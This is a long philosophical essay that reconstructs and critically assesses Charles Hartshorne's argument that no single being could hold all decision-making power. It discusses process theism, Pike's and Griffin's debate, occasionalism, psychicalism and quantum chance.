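# Hartshorne's argument that no being could hold all the power

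## What idea of omnipotence was Hartshorne attacking?

Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000) was an American philosopher who spent most of his long career on the concept of God. He argued that omnipotence is an incoherent idea if it means that one being decides everything that happens. This is a stronger claim than that no such being exists. In *Six Common Mistakes about God*, the opening chapter of his 1984 book *Omnipotence and Other Theological Mistakes*, he compared traditional talk of divine perfection to the phrase "greatest possible number", which is easy to say but refers to nothing. He thought much the same of omnipotence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism*, he remarked in 1978 that the traditional concept of omnipotence was not coherent enough even to be false.

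Hartshorne was born in Pennsylvania, the son of an Anglican minister. He served as a medic in France in the First World War, took his doctorate at Harvard in 1923 and later taught at Chicago, Emory and Texas. In 1925 Harvard gave him two jobs, editing the papers of the American philosopher C. S. Peirce and assisting Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), the English mathematician who had turned to metaphysics. Most of the main elements of Hartshorne's philosophy were in place before he knew Whitehead's work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Hartshorne*, though readers often take him for Whitehead's disciple. The two men may also have differed on omnipotence. The philosopher Nelson Pike (1982), in *Process Theodicy and the Concept of Power*, suspected that Whitehead's later writings leave no room for an omnipotent being. Hartshorne still held that God has the greatest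 possible power, but he thought theologians misunderstood what that power would be.

Process theism, the view of God that comes from these two men, holds that God and creatures affect each other and that both are creative. Every real individual settles some part of what happens, however small, and God is the supreme creative power but not the only one. God's existence does not depend on any particular creature, but God's experience depends on them all. If a bird sings at dawn, God knows it as singing, and God would have known something else had the bird slept. Process theists also generally deny creation from nothing, the doctrine that God made the world without any earlier material and could have made no world at all.

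Classical theism is Hartshorne's name for the older and much larger tradition in which God is unchanging, omnipotent and unaffected by the world. Its chief example is the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that only God creates in the proper sense of the word and that the existence of creatures makes no difference to God's being. In *The Formally Possible Doctrines of God*, Hartshorne (1941) also included Augustine, Maimonides, Leibniz, Calvin, Kant and some schools of Hindu thought. The group is so broad that an objection to Calvin may not apply to Maimonides.

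### What "all-powerful" can mean

Hartshorne was not attacking the strongest idea of omnipotence, the power to do anything, even the impossible. Descartes seems to have held this idea, since he supposed in a letter of 1630 that God could bring about logically inconsistent states of affairs, such as a circle with unequal radii. Aquinas and Maimonides had already rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, they argued that if someone could bring about an impossible state of affairs, it could obtain and so would not be impossible. Aquinas also denied that God could change the past or act against God's own nature. Hartshorne agreed with Aquinas on all these points, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Hartshorne*.

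A more cautious definition gives an omnipotent being the power to do anything whose description is consistent. This is the usual reading of Aquinas, though he may not have held exactly this view. But a description can be consistent even when it is inconsistent to say that God brought about what it describes. In an example Pike takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, there could be a state of affairs that God did not bring about, but God could not bring about such a state of affairs. Pike therefore amends the definition, so that a being is omnipotent if it can bring about whatever it is possible for that being to bring about. Hartshorne could accept that wording, and he could also accept a definition in terms of maximal power, on which a being is omnipotent if no being could exceed its overall power. He disagrees about what one being can bring about when other beings exist, which neither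 definition settles.

Two further meanings concern those other beings directly. One is the ability to determine every act of everyone else, whether or not the omnipotent being ever uses it, which Pike calls the standard view of omnipotence. The other is actually making every decision, so that no other agent makes any. A king who could write every letter his subjects send would still have that ability if he let them write their own, but if he wrote every letter himself, they would write none.

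In 1945 Hartshorne described monopolistic omnipotence as "the wielding by one agent of all the power there is or could be". He did not always distinguish wielding all power from having the ability to do so. In 1984 he introduced his target as the power to determine every detail of what happens, but a few lines later he attacked a God who does determine every detail.

Pike thought that nobody before Hartshorne had treated power as something one being could have all of. If one child owns all the marbles, the others have none, but two people can have the same power, as Pike and his son could each shatter the glass on Pike's desk. The process philosopher David Ray Griffin replied in *Actuality, Possibility, and Theodicy* by citing the theologians' own texts. Luther wrote that God does all things and that free will belongs to us no more than divinity does. Calvin denied that God's omnipotence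 is ever idle, and said that people who distinguish between God's doing a thing and merely permitting it "babble and talk absurdly". Augustine and Aquinas mostly denied in words that God has all the power, but Griffin argued that they accepted it in effect. The evidence looks good for Luther and Calvin. For Aquinas it is an inference, and a contestable one, since he insisted that creatures are real causes. So some theologians did hold the view Hartshorne attacked, though not the whole tradition he named.

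### The tyrant ideal of power

In Hartshorne's account, theologians came to such a view by reasoning that God must be worthy of worship, and so must excel all others in power and have the highest conceivable form of it. He agreed with them up to this point, but complained that they hardly asked what the highest form of power is. It seemed obvious to them that it was the power to determine every detail of what happens in the world. He called this "the tyrant ideal of power", in which the subject only thinks that he decides, while in reality the tyrant has made the decision for him.

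Hartshorne thought theologians partly saw the difficulty, because they had to define sin as disobeying God's will, and nobody can disobey a will that decides everything. He found two evasions in their work, and had Aquinas especially in mind. One was to say that God only permits the sin. Permission ordinarily covers an outline and leaves the details to the person who receives it. A mother who lets her son go out for the evening does not choose his every step. If God decides every detail of the act, "permits" loses its usual meaning. The other evasion was to say that God decides both what the creature will do and that the creature will do it freely. Hartshorne compared this to gangsters who tell a man what he is going to do and add that he is going to like it.

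Hartshorne's charge that a God with all the power would be a tyrant is good polemic, but it mixes a moral objection with a logical one. "Tyrant" expresses a moral judgement that a convinced Calvinist may not share. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because real tyrants rule by threats, and a threat only has a point if the person who hears it can still refuse. Hartshorne contrasted the tyrant with the good parent, who wants the child to decide more and more for itself as its intelligence grows, and he quoted Whitehead's complaint that the Church had given God the properties of Caesar. These comparisons bear on which kind of power deserves admiration, but they don't show that the other kind is impossible. Hartshorne called omnipotence, as people usually conceive it, "a false or indeed absurd ideal", and to show that it was absurd he needed a separate argument about what it is for several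 beings to exist and act together.

### Why evil made the question pressing

Hartshorne was attacking the idea that God decides every detail of what happens. If that were true, God would have decided on each case of cancer, and a patient could reasonably ask why God gave her the disease. Hartshorne thought the question absurd and blamed theologians for it.

In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that three propositions cannot all be true: God is omnipotent, God is perfectly good, and evil exists. To derive the contradiction, he added two rules: a good being always eliminates evil if it can, and there is no limit to what an omnipotent being can do. Hartshorne's view of power contradicts the second rule, at least if that rule means one being could rid the world of evil by itself. Hartshorne had published his argument by 1941, so it did not begin as a reply to Mackie, but Griffin made it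 into one in *God, Power, and Evil* (1976).

Many believers answer the problem of evil by saying that God could determine everything but chose to give human beings freedom, which they misuse. Hartshorne thought this answer better than nothing but much too narrow, because human misdeeds explain only some disease and do not explain why animals go hungry or suffer from parasites. His own solution was to extend freedom to everything. He saw human freedom as a magnified case of something that runs through all of nature "down to the very atoms and still farther". This accounts for animal suffering, but it requires a very large claim about what atoms are like.

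Hartshorne raised three difficulties against omnipotence: evil, the disorder in nature, with its monstrosities and chance mutations, and the conflict between one being having all the power and other beings having any. Only the conflict over power would remain in an orderly, painless world. Dombrowski (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Prolegomena to the Concept of God When Dealing with the Question*: someone persuaded by the problem of evil may still wish there were an omnipotent God, whereas the argument from power casts doubt on whether the idea of such a God is coherent.

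### Where the argument appears, and where it came from

Hartshorne made the case over more than forty years. In a chapter of *Man's Vision of God* (1941), he sorted all possible doctrines by whether God is absolutely unsurpassable in all respects, in some or in none, and defended the middle group. He argued in only a few lines of that chapter that being an individual and having some power are "two aspects of the same thing", so even perfect power must leave something for others to decide. This was part of a much wider attack on classical theism. Gragg, in *What Is Supreme Reality?*, counts omnipotence as one of six inconsistencies that Hartshorne attributes to classical theism in the book, including others about God's knowledge, love and bliss.

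Hartshorne's entry "Omnipotence" in Vergilius Ferm's *An Encyclopedia of Religion* (1945) supplied the label "monopolistic" for the view he rejected. It argued instead for a social view, in which the greatest possible power influences all other beings while each keeps some decision of its own. The third chapter of *The Divine Relativity* (1948) opens with the questions of whether we have no power if God has it all, and whether God commits our sins. *Omnipotence and Other Theological Mistakes* (1984) retold the argument for general readers. The thesis barely changed, but the 1941 text relies on what it is to be an individual, while the 1984 chapter says much more about what it is to decide. It includes a case in which two agents decide separately and the combined result is one that neither decided.

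Hartshorne claimed little originality. He often cited a passage in Plato's *Sophist* where a speaker proposes that the mark of a real thing is its power to act or to be acted upon. The passage gives him only limited support because, as Dombrowski concedes, Plato's "or" allows for a being that acts on everything and is never acted upon, which is close to what Aquinas took God to be. Hartshorne and Whitehead therefore proposed to read "and" instead. Hartshorne credited Aristotle and Epicurus with admitting real chance. In the eleventh century, Omar Khayyam pictured people as helpless pieces that God moves about a checkerboard and then puts back in the closet. Hartshorne thought these verses had virtually refuted the medieval doctrine of God's power in its own day. He credited Peirce, William James and John Dewey with seeing, before many physicists did, that causal laws limit what happens without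 fixing it completely. His favourite forerunner on freedom was perhaps Jules Lequier, a nineteenth-century French Catholic philosopher, who told God "Thou hast created me creator of myself" and held that even God waits to see what a person decides.

### Two ideas of freedom

Lequier's God has something to wait for only if people have what philosophers call libertarian freedom. This requires that a person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. If Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy freely in this sense, he could have held his fire even with everything in the world just as it was the moment before.

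Compatibilism is the view that an act can be free even though earlier causes fully determined it. A compatibilist will typically say that Oswald's act was free if he acted on his own reasons and nobody forced him, even if his upbringing and circumstances made the act certain.

Hartshorne had little patience with compatibilism. He said compatibilists treat deciding as a psychological process of weighing motives and do not seriously ask what that process does to the causal structure of the world. He thought "voluntary" was a good enough word for what they describe. A decision, in his sense, settles something that was open until then. It need not be conscious, so he could attribute decisions to infants, chimpanzees and even molecules.

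If deciding means settling what was open, then almost by definition a God who has settled everything leaves nobody else a decision to make. A compatibilist can answer that God might determine every act through the creature's own character and reasons, and that the creature would still be deciding in the sense people ordinarily care about. Hartshorne wrote in 1984 that many philosophers were compatibilists. He thought they were misusing the word "freedom", but his argument succeeds only if their mistake was more than verbal.

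## How does the argument run, step by step?

Hartshorne never set his argument out as a list. He gave it a sentence or two at a time, often ran several premises together, and left the reader to join them up. In order, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A world consists of many actual beings.
2. To be actual is to decide something.
3. Only one agent can make a particular decision.
4. So if one being made every decision, no other being would decide anything, and there would be no other actual beings.
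5. So a monopoly of power over a world is impossible.

The monopoly in step 5 is a monopoly on decisions. Hartshorne made this clear in *Omnipotence and Other Theological Mistakes* by adding "of decision making" in brackets after "all power".

The first two premises usually appear together. Hartshorne stated both in a passage of *The Divine Relativity* (1948) that *Three Types of Divine Power* quotes at length, where he wrote that a world must consist of "local agents making their own decisions". They are better kept apart, because someone can agree that the world contains many things but deny that all of them decide. His slogan for premise 2 alone was "To be is to create", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1970 book. In 1984 he explained that to be an individual is to act in a way that no other individual, and no set of past causes, fully determines. Premise 3 appears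 almost word for word later in the same chapter, where he wrote that "only one agent can genuinely make a certain concrete decision".

Premise 2 is about true individuals, such as people, other animals and molecules. It doesn't apply to chess pieces, which Hartshorne agreed decide nothing. He regarded a chess piece as a crowd of molecules, and thought that describing what a crowd does is shorthand for describing what its members do. Griffin, following Whitehead, divided things more finely and counted single moments of experience as the basic individuals, so that a person's mind is a long series of them.

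### Does the conclusion follow?

Suppose that one being, G, makes every decision there is. By premise 3, nobody else makes any of those decisions, and there are no others left to make. By premise 2, a thing that decides nothing is not actual, so G is the only actual being. But premise 1 requires many actual beings, so if there is a world, G cannot make every decision.

Step 5 concludes that a monopoly on power is impossible, so the premises must be true of any possible world. If everything in our world merely happened to decide something, nobody would hold a monopoly here, but God might have held one over some other world. Hartshorne thought the premises met this requirement. Griffin agreed, believing that metaphysical truths, properly stated, have no conceivable alternative, though he admitted that people are bad at telling what is conceivable. He also acknowledged that logic can show that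 an argument is valid, but that whether to accept its conclusion depends on what one thinks an actual being is. He offered his own account of that as a hypothesis, which is a modest basis for telling opponents that their idea makes no sense.

Critics dispute all three premises. Classical theists agree that this world contains many beings, but they think God could have existed alone. Against premise 2, Pike pointed to Descartes, who believed in material objects with no power to determine themselves. Pike thought it preposterous that Descartes had just misunderstood the words "actual being". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas held that a single result can belong wholly to two different causes, so he would have rejected premise 3.

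Steps 4 and 5 follow from the premises. But step 5 concerns a being that makes every decision, and many theologians have believed in a God who doesn't. The argument applies directly to the views of Luther and Calvin, but *Three Types of Divine Power* lists Augustine and Aquinas as holding that God could exercise all power and delegates some of it. Pike and Griffin disagreed about whether such reasoning also rules out a God who could decide everything but doesn't.

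### A dinner for two

Suppose Joan and Peter are out to dinner, and their table is the whole world. It has two people, as premise 1 requires. Joan orders soup and Peter orders fish, so each decides something, as premise 2 requires. By premise 3, the decision to have fish is Peter's alone. If Joan disapproves, she can tell the waiter to bring him chicken, but that is her own decision about what the waiter brings. Peter still has to decide whether to eat it.

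If Joan makes all of Peter's decisions, she decides what he orders, whether he eats, how he lifts his fork, what he makes of the taste and whether he minds any of this. Nothing is left for Peter to decide, so by premise 2 there is no Peter, and at most a puppet is sitting in his chair (step 4). Joan can therefore make every decision at the table only when she is alone there (step 5).

Joan could order for Peter every night of their lives and still be far from holding all the power, because he would have thousands of other decisions to make every hour. Many readers will object that Peter would still exist even if Joan decided everything for him. A patient under a general anaesthetic, for example, decides nothing about the operation but does not stop existing. Hartshorne could answer that the patient's body is itself a society of smaller individuals that are all still active, but this reply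 depends on substantial claims about cells, and the dinner example provides no evidence for them.

### Why many can know but only one can decide

Premise 3 is about particular decisions because two people can easily make the same decision in outline. Joan and Peter can both decide that Peter will have fish. Hartshorne meant the whole act in its detail, and he illustrated this with a real case of hypnosis. The hypnotist told his subject that he would later open the window. Although the day was cold and the room was not too warm, the subject opened it and gave ingenious reasons. Hartshorne thought the hypnotist had only narrowed the options, even though he seems to have made the decision. There are countless ways to open a window, and as far as anyone could show, the timing, the exact arm movements and the reasons were the subject's own.

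This is convincing about hypnotists, because they work by giving instructions, and instructions leave details open. Hartshorne thought the same would be true of God, however persuasive God might be, because what God proposes to a creature is also only an outline. But some theologians think that God makes each act directly, down to the last detail, without proposing anything, so they will not find the comparison with a hypnotist very useful.

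Premise 3 also explains why Hartshorne treated "all power" and "all knowledge" differently. Many people can know that two and three make five, or that Brutus assassinated Caesar, without taking anything away from each other's knowledge. So God can know every truth while human beings know some of the same truths. But only Brutus could make Brutus's decision, and once he had made it, nobody could settle the matter again.

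Hartshorne did think the usual idea of omniscience needed correcting, but for another reason. In his view, God knows the past as definite and the future as partly indefinite, since a decision nobody has made yet does not exist to be known. He credited this idea to the Socinians, followers of the sixteenth-century thinker Fausto Socinus. God still knows everything there is to know, and this takes no knowledge away from creatures.

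The contrast between knowing and deciding also helps answer Pike's complaint that power is not like marbles. Pike was right about abilities, since he and his son might both be able to break the same glass. But decisions are like marbles, because by premise 3 each has one owner. If the son breaks the glass, the decision to break it is the son's alone, and if Pike made every decision in the house, his son would make none. Griffin told Pike that Whitehead primarily meant the power to decide when he spoke of the power inherent in an individual.

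This answers the example of the glass well, but it relies heavily on premise 3. Even if a decision closes the question for anyone who comes later, two agents might still be able to settle it together in a single act, as Aquinas believed God and creatures do.

### Decisions about what?

Hartshorne's most compressed statement of the argument is on page 138 of *The Divine Relativity*, in a passage that *Three Types of Divine Power* quotes. He wrote that a cosmic power that determined all decisions would make no sense, because its decisions "could refer to nothing except themselves" and could not result in a world. The second reason repeats step 4, that if only one being decides anything, there is nobody else for a world to consist of. The first reason goes further because it also covers a God who exists alone. Such a God would make every decision, which step 5 does not rule out because it is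 only about power over a world.

In 1984 Hartshorne wrote that if no creature had any freedom, there would be at most God alone, making divine decisions, and he asked what those decisions could be about. A God who decided everything would be like a woman playing chess against herself, responding only to her own moves, except that God would not even have a board to play on.

The question is easier to answer than Hartshorne supposed. A composer alone in a room makes decisions about notes, and classical theists think that God, before there was any world, could decide whether to make one. Hartshorne's reply depends on the further belief that God always has some world, although no particular world is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this belief to both Whitehead and Hartshorne. Without it, the argument on page 138 shows at most that a God who decided everything would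 be alone, which is not obviously a contradiction.

Hartshorne was also slightly more cautious in 1984 than in 1948. He now wrote that traditional omnipotence condemns God to a dead world, "probably not distinguishable from no world at all". Earlier in the chapter he allowed for "an utterly dead" world, but added that some people, himself included, doubted whether the idea made sense. His "probably" leaves open the possibility of a dead world. If one is possible, premise 2 is not true of every world, and one being could hold a monopoly over that one. Hartshorne would then have shown only that nobody can have a monopoly over a world in which others really decide things. This would still be a problem for Calvin, provided that people are among the things that decide.

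### Is this a limit on God?

Hartshorne expected religious readers to ask, "So you dare to limit the power of God?" He denied that he was doing so. A limit makes sense only if there could be something beyond it. A speed limit restricts a car because the car could go faster, but Hartshorne thought there could be no power greater than God's. In the passage from page 138, he complained that people had long talked of limiting God's power to save human freedom, as if the unlimited power made sense. He preferred to say that God's power is the greatest possible, and that even such power is "one power among others".

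According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas likewise denied that being unable to make a circle with unequal radii limits God. Dombrowski, in *Prolegomena to the Concept of God When Dealing with the Question*, adds that classical theists admit in other contexts that there is no power to make impossibilities true. He argues that power over us would not really be power over us if we had no being or power of our own.

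Other philosophers have found the word "limit" hard to avoid. Pike was surprised that process thinkers did not simply say that God has limited power, which would have given them a much quicker answer to the problem of evil. William Alston, in *Hartshorne and Aquinas*, summed up Hartshorne's position by saying that God has all the power any one agent could have, but with "metaphysical limitations". Hartshorne could have accepted everything in this summary except the word "limitations". As Griffin explained, if no being in any possible world could do a certain thing, a God who cannot do it still has as much power as a God could have.

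This reply depends on the five steps. If a critic can show that one being could make every decision in a world, then Hartshorne's God has less than the greatest possible power, and "limited" is the right word. Hartshorne did not think this danger was real. He thought the tradition had itself limited God terribly by leaving out the power to foster creativity in even the least of the creatures.

Hartshorne made a similar point in 1978, when he remarked that the traditional concept of omnipotence was not coherent enough to be false. The claim that Peter ordered steak is false, but we know what would have made it true. On Hartshorne's view, no dinner we could imagine would make it true that Joan made all of Peter's decisions and that Peter made them too.

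The remark causes trouble if taken literally, because logicians ordinarily count a contradiction as false, and Hartshorne argues by finding a contradiction. Griffin came closer to the literal reading when he called the idea of an actual being without power meaningless. Pike objected that if the phrase "an actual being without power" means nothing, then the sentence "No actual being is without power", which Griffin wanted to assert, means nothing either. It is safer to read Hartshorne as claiming that traditional omnipotence contradicts the three premises, which he thought nobody could coherently deny. His own vocabulary varied. In the 1984 chapter he made two different complaints, calling the idea that one divine decision settles everything "bizarre" and the idea of absolutely controlled creatures "nonsense".

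### The social view

If no being can hold all the power, then the greatest possible power over others must be power over beings who have some of their own. Hartshorne had named this the social view of omnipotence in 1945. He held that God influences everything that happens, whereas each of us affects only a tiny part of the cosmos, and that no conceivable being could have power of a better kind. He was willing to call such a God omnipotent, but he thought the word had misled so many people that it would be better to drop it.

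Influence may succeed completely without guaranteeing the result. In a passage that Pike quotes, Griffin imagined a father who prevents any fights between his children for fifteen years. The father could not have guaranteed this, because it also depended on what the children did. In the same way, Joan might recommend the fish so well that Peter orders it every time, but Peter would still be the one ordering it.

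Step 5 does not fully establish Hartshorne's social view, because it allows for a being that makes almost every decision in the world and leaves one to each of the others. Peter might choose a single plate of fish in his whole life while Joan decided the rest. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as an individual. Hartshorne thought that whatever a person's past and character may offer, the person at that moment must still decide how to respond. If each moment of Peter's experience is an actual being, as Griffin also held, then by premise 2 each moment decides something, and Joan cannot make all of Peter's decisions even for an afternoon. But this is a much larger claim than most people would mean to make by agreeing that Peter makes his own decisions.

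## Must there be other beings with power of their own?

To rule out a monopoly of power, Hartshorne has to assume that the world contains other beings and that every one of them decides something. The second assumption (premise 2) is bolder, since it covers molecules as well as people.

The oldest support Hartshorne offered for this claim is the line at 247e of Plato's *Sophist* about the power to act or to be acted upon. Even with "and" in place of Plato's "or", the line doesn't show that things decide anything. A hailstone acts on a car by denting it, and the sun acts on the hailstone by melting it, but neither has to choose between open possibilities. Hartshorne needed an account of what happens when one thing affects another, and he shared most of that account with Whitehead.

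Whitehead thought the world ultimately consists of brief events, not lasting things. Each event takes in the events before it and combines them in its own way, becoming one more event for later ones to take in. In his words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "The many become one, and are increased by one." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, memory was the main model for this. Suppose a woman remembers her wedding. The memory could not exist without the wedding, but the wedding did not contain the memory. Whether she thinks of the speeches or the rain, and whether she smiles, depends partly on what she makes of the day now. Hartshorne thought every event was like this. An event could not happen without its past, but the past never determines it completely. The event itself has to supply the rest, which is what he meant by creating.

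This is a good description of remembering, but it assumes that the past leaves something open. A determinist will reply that the wedding and everything that has happened to the woman since fix exactly what she remembers and how she feels about it. Her memory also gives little support to a claim about molecules. As *Reading notes on Creative Synthesis and Philosophic Method* (2005) points out, even if every experience is a creative putting-together of this kind, some such acts may not be experiences.

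### From infants to atoms

Hartshorne tried to extend feeling and freedom from humans down to atoms in small steps. If chimpanzees have no freedom, he asked, how much does an infant have, when an adult chimpanzee is much more intelligent? A paramecium, a one-celled animal, swims without muscles, so he saw no reason why it should not feel something without nerves. He held that molecules and then atoms have less and less feeling and freedom, but always some. He called this doctrine psychicalism.

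A gradual series can still contain a sharp break, as when water cools slowly and then freezes. Hartshorne's answer was that if minds first appeared in a world that had contained nothing mental, someone would have to explain how, and he thought this was the mind-body problem again. That is a fair reason to take his view seriously, but minds may have appeared that way even if nobody can explain how.

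The philosopher Karl Popper objected that elementary particles cannot have inner states, because they are identical whatever has happened to them. Every proton, for example, has the same mass, charge and spin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies for Hartshorne that protons behave differently in an unstable hydrogen nucleus and in a stable lead one, so they do respond to their surroundings. But someone who thinks protons are inert would expect that too, since even a marble with no inner life rolls differently on carpet than on a hard floor.

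Hartshorne also argued more generally from the nature of laws. A law is general, whereas what an individual does is always particular. The principle of kindness forbids many ways of treating a sick neighbour, but it doesn't tell a man whether to bring her soup or mow her lawn. Hartshorne thought that natural laws likewise limit individuals without ever fixing exactly what they do. Moral principles do leave such details open, but physicists apply a law to a particular earlier state of the world, and if the law is strict enough, the two together yield one particular result. Hartshorne replied that nobody could ever know the earlier state completely. Determinism could still be true, though, even if this prevents anyone from proving it.

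Hartshorne's argument was stronger where he followed Peirce in claiming that determinists cannot eliminate contingency altogether. Even if the first state of the universe fixed everything since, that doesn't explain why the first state was as it was. Either the whole course of the world could have been otherwise, all at once, or smaller things could have been otherwise as they came along. Hartshorne preferred the second option, with contingency "seeping into the world bit by bit". But a Calvinist will readily accept the first, because it leaves room for a single free decision by God that settled everything.

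### What quantum physics adds

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the laws of nature and the present state of the world fix only the probabilities of what happens next. Physicists can predict that about half of a large sample of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, will decay within about twelve years, but not when any particular atom will. Hartshorne (1967) wrote in *A Natural Theology for Our Time* that if atoms obey only statistical laws, "then creativity may indeed be universal". Einstein had said he could not believe in a God who throws dice, and Hartshorne answered that to have free creatures is, in effect, to throw dice.

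Hartshorne was right to write "may", because statistical laws don't show that an atom settles anything. They only remove the objection to premise 2 that an atom could hardly settle anything if strict laws and earlier events had already settled everything. Perhaps nothing settles when an atom decays. He needed the decay to be partly the atom's own doing, and measurements of decay rates are not evidence for or against that.

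Hartshorne defined chance as what no agent decides and the past does not fully determine. Quantum mechanics is at most evidence for the second condition, so God might still decide what the past leaves open. A Calvinist can accept every statistical law of quantum mechanics and add that God chooses when each atom decays.

Not all physicists read quantum theory as Hartshorne did. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and nothing happens by chance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartshorne never considered this interpretation. It conflicts with his belief that whenever one possibility becomes actual, it rules out others.

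Even if physicists agreed that chance is real in our world, that would not establish Hartshorne's premises, which have to be true of every possible world. He thought that Peirce and others had already defeated determinism and that quantum mechanics merely confirmed that science could do without it, so he did not rest his case on the new physics. Late in life he admitted that he knew too little physics to be confident about such topics.

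### Creatures that do nothing

Many philosophers have believed that some things decide nothing. Pike's example was Descartes, who held that a body is simply something extended in space. Hartshorne could answer that scientists have since found a great deal of activity inside even the most inert-looking stone. But people understood Descartes's claim, and they had to investigate stones to find out whether it was true.

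Occasionalists went further and held that creatures are real but that God is the only true cause. On their view, when a flame touches cotton, God burns the cotton, and the touch of the flame is just the occasion for it. The view developed among Muslim theologians of the Ash'arite school, and its most famous source is *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* by al-Ghazali (c. 1055–1111). To leave room for miracles, al-Ghazali argued that a supposed cause and its supposed effect are separate things, and that the existence of one never implies the existence of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism*, some scholars now doubt that he was an occasionalist himself, because he may have accepted that creatures are causes of a weaker kind. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche clearly was one. He wrote in *The Search for Truth* (1674–75) that "there is only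 one true cause because there is only one true God".

Malebranche's most persuasive argument begins with a belief that many of his opponents shared, that creatures would vanish if God stopped keeping them in existence. Louis de la Forge, a French physician, had already used a version of it for bodies. It goes roughly like this:

1. God keeps a ball in existence by continuing to create it at every moment.
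2. God cannot create a ball without putting it in some particular place.
3. So at every moment God decides where the ball is.
4. The ball moves when God creates it in one place after another, so no foot and no other ball can have moved it.

Malebranche thought the same about minds. He held that God cannot keep Peter in existence at dinner without creating him in some particular state, such as wanting the fish. Peter would then be real, and would really want the fish, but God would have settled that he wanted it. Hartshorne said a world of this kind was impossible.

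Some other arguments for occasionalism are less of a threat to Hartshorne's argument. Malebranche also argued from the passivity of bodies, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Occasionalism*, that argument works only for people who agree with Descartes that a body is nothing but extension. The argument from God's sustaining the world doesn't depend on any theory of matter.

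Hartshorne would probably have attacked the argument's second step. In his reply to a Thomist critic, *Clarke's Thomistic Critique*, Hartshorne (1990) distinguished between conditions that are enough to make a thing possible and conditions that are enough to make it actual. He agreed that nothing is possible without God, but it doesn't follow that God makes each thing actual in all its detail. On this view God makes Peter's evening possible, and Peter has to complete it. This blocks the argument, but only by assuming that Peter has some power to complete things, which Malebranche denied.

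Hartshorne had a better reply in 1967. He wrote that if only God really acts, the word "act" has no ordinary meaning left. We learn the word from people who bake bread and slam doors, and if none of them has ever done anything, it is hard to explain what we mean when we say that God acts. This is a good challenge to occasionalism, but it doesn't quite prove a contradiction, because people can get an idea from something that only seems to happen. Children who watch a magician appear to saw a woman in half understand what really sawing her in half would be. Malebranche could say that we get the idea of acting from seeming to act, and that only God really acts.

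Hartshorne might also ask what makes Peter more than a thought in God's mind if he does nothing. An occasionalist can answer that when Peter burns his tongue, it hurts him. A being that feels pain is surely someone, even if he decides nothing. Hartshorne believed that to feel anything is already to respond to it in one's own way, so he would not have accepted that Peter could feel pain and decide nothing. They therefore disagree about whether experience could be wholly passive. Hartshorne's account of memory makes it plausible that our experience is not wholly passive, but it does not show that no experience could be.

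### Which kind of impossibility?

Griffin had claimed that actual beings have power of their own by definition. Pike objected that we can't learn what powers things have from definitions. If process philosophers stipulate that an "actual being" is one that decides, Malebranche can call his creatures something else and they will be no harder to conceive. Pike added that Whitehead had never treated the claim as true by definition. Whitehead compared philosophy to an aeroplane flight that starts from the facts in one field, rises into "the thin air of generalization" and lands again to test the resulting theory against facts elsewhere. This method can give good support to a hypothesis, but it won't show that people who reject the hypothesis are contradicting themselves.

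Pike therefore distinguished two kinds of impossibility. A state of affairs is logically impossible if a contradiction follows from its description, as with a married bachelor. It is metaphysically impossible, in his sense, if it conflicts with a true principle about the basic nature of reality. He compared this to physical impossibility. A spaceship that travels faster than light conflicts with the laws of physics, but a novelist who describes one hasn't contradicted herself.

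If premise 2 is true only as a metaphysical principle, nobody could hold a monopoly of power over a world like ours. That would be an important discovery, but it would not make the idea of such a monopoly incoherent, any more than Einstein made the novelist's spaceship incoherent. To show incoherence, Hartshorne needed a logical contradiction or something very like one. Pike allowed that the idea of one being completely determining another might contain a hidden contradiction, but he thought it was Griffin's job to derive it. He also asked for "some whisper of evidence" that the metaphysical principle was true.

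Many philosophers now use "metaphysically impossible" in a stronger sense than Pike did. Since Saul Kripke's work in the 1970s, they have commonly held that water could not have been anything but H₂O, although denying this is not a contradiction in terms. If premise 2 were necessary in this way, a monopoly over a world would be impossible without exception. But the idea of one would still make sense, just as people talked sensibly about water for thousands of years without knowing it was H₂O.

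Hartshorne did not accept that metaphysics falls short of logic in this way. He held that every conceivable experience would illustrate a metaphysical truth and none could count against it. His notion of logical impossibility was also broad. In a passage quoted in Craighead's *Non-Being and Hartshorne's Concept of God* (1971), he called a state of affairs logically possible if its description "makes sense" and involves no contradictions. So he could admit that no contradiction follows from the words "a creature that decides nothing" and still maintain that they make no sense. Craighead, whose doctoral committee had included Hartshorne, complained that Hartshorne never clearly explained what "makes sense" means. The complaint is fair, because Descartes and Malebranche seem to make sense, and Hartshorne needed a test that would show they don't.

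In *Could There Have Been Nothing?*, his reply to Craighead, Hartshorne (1971) said that psychicalism follows from the existence of God, for which he had half a dozen reasons. This argument is weak against Aquinas and Malebranche, who already believed in God but did not think psychicalism followed. Hartshorne also remarked that "all proof rests on intuition somewhere". If premise 2 rests on an intuition that Malebranche did not share, it is still a serious hypothesis about what things are like, but Hartshorne was not entitled to call its denial nonsense.

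### Could God have existed alone?

Premise 1 looks much safer, since there plainly is a world with many beings in it. But classical theists believe that God made it from nothing and could have made no world at all. Aquinas treated this separately from whether the world had a beginning. He accepted on faith that it did, but he thought God could have made a universe with no first moment. Such a universe would still have depended entirely on God, as an endless song would still depend on its singer.

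If God could have existed alone, God could have made every decision, even if God could never have held all the power while other beings existed. Creatures would then have power only because God chose to create them. Hartshorne holds that God could never have kept all the power, because God always has some world.

Hartshorne defended this partly by arguing that "Something exists" is a necessary truth. Every negative statement, he thought, depends on something positive. For example, there are no swans on a lake if something else occupies every part of it. But if nothing existed, nothing could make the statement "Nothing exists" true. Nobody could observe that it was true either, because the observer would exist. He also agreed with the pragmatists that a belief nobody could ever act on is only words.

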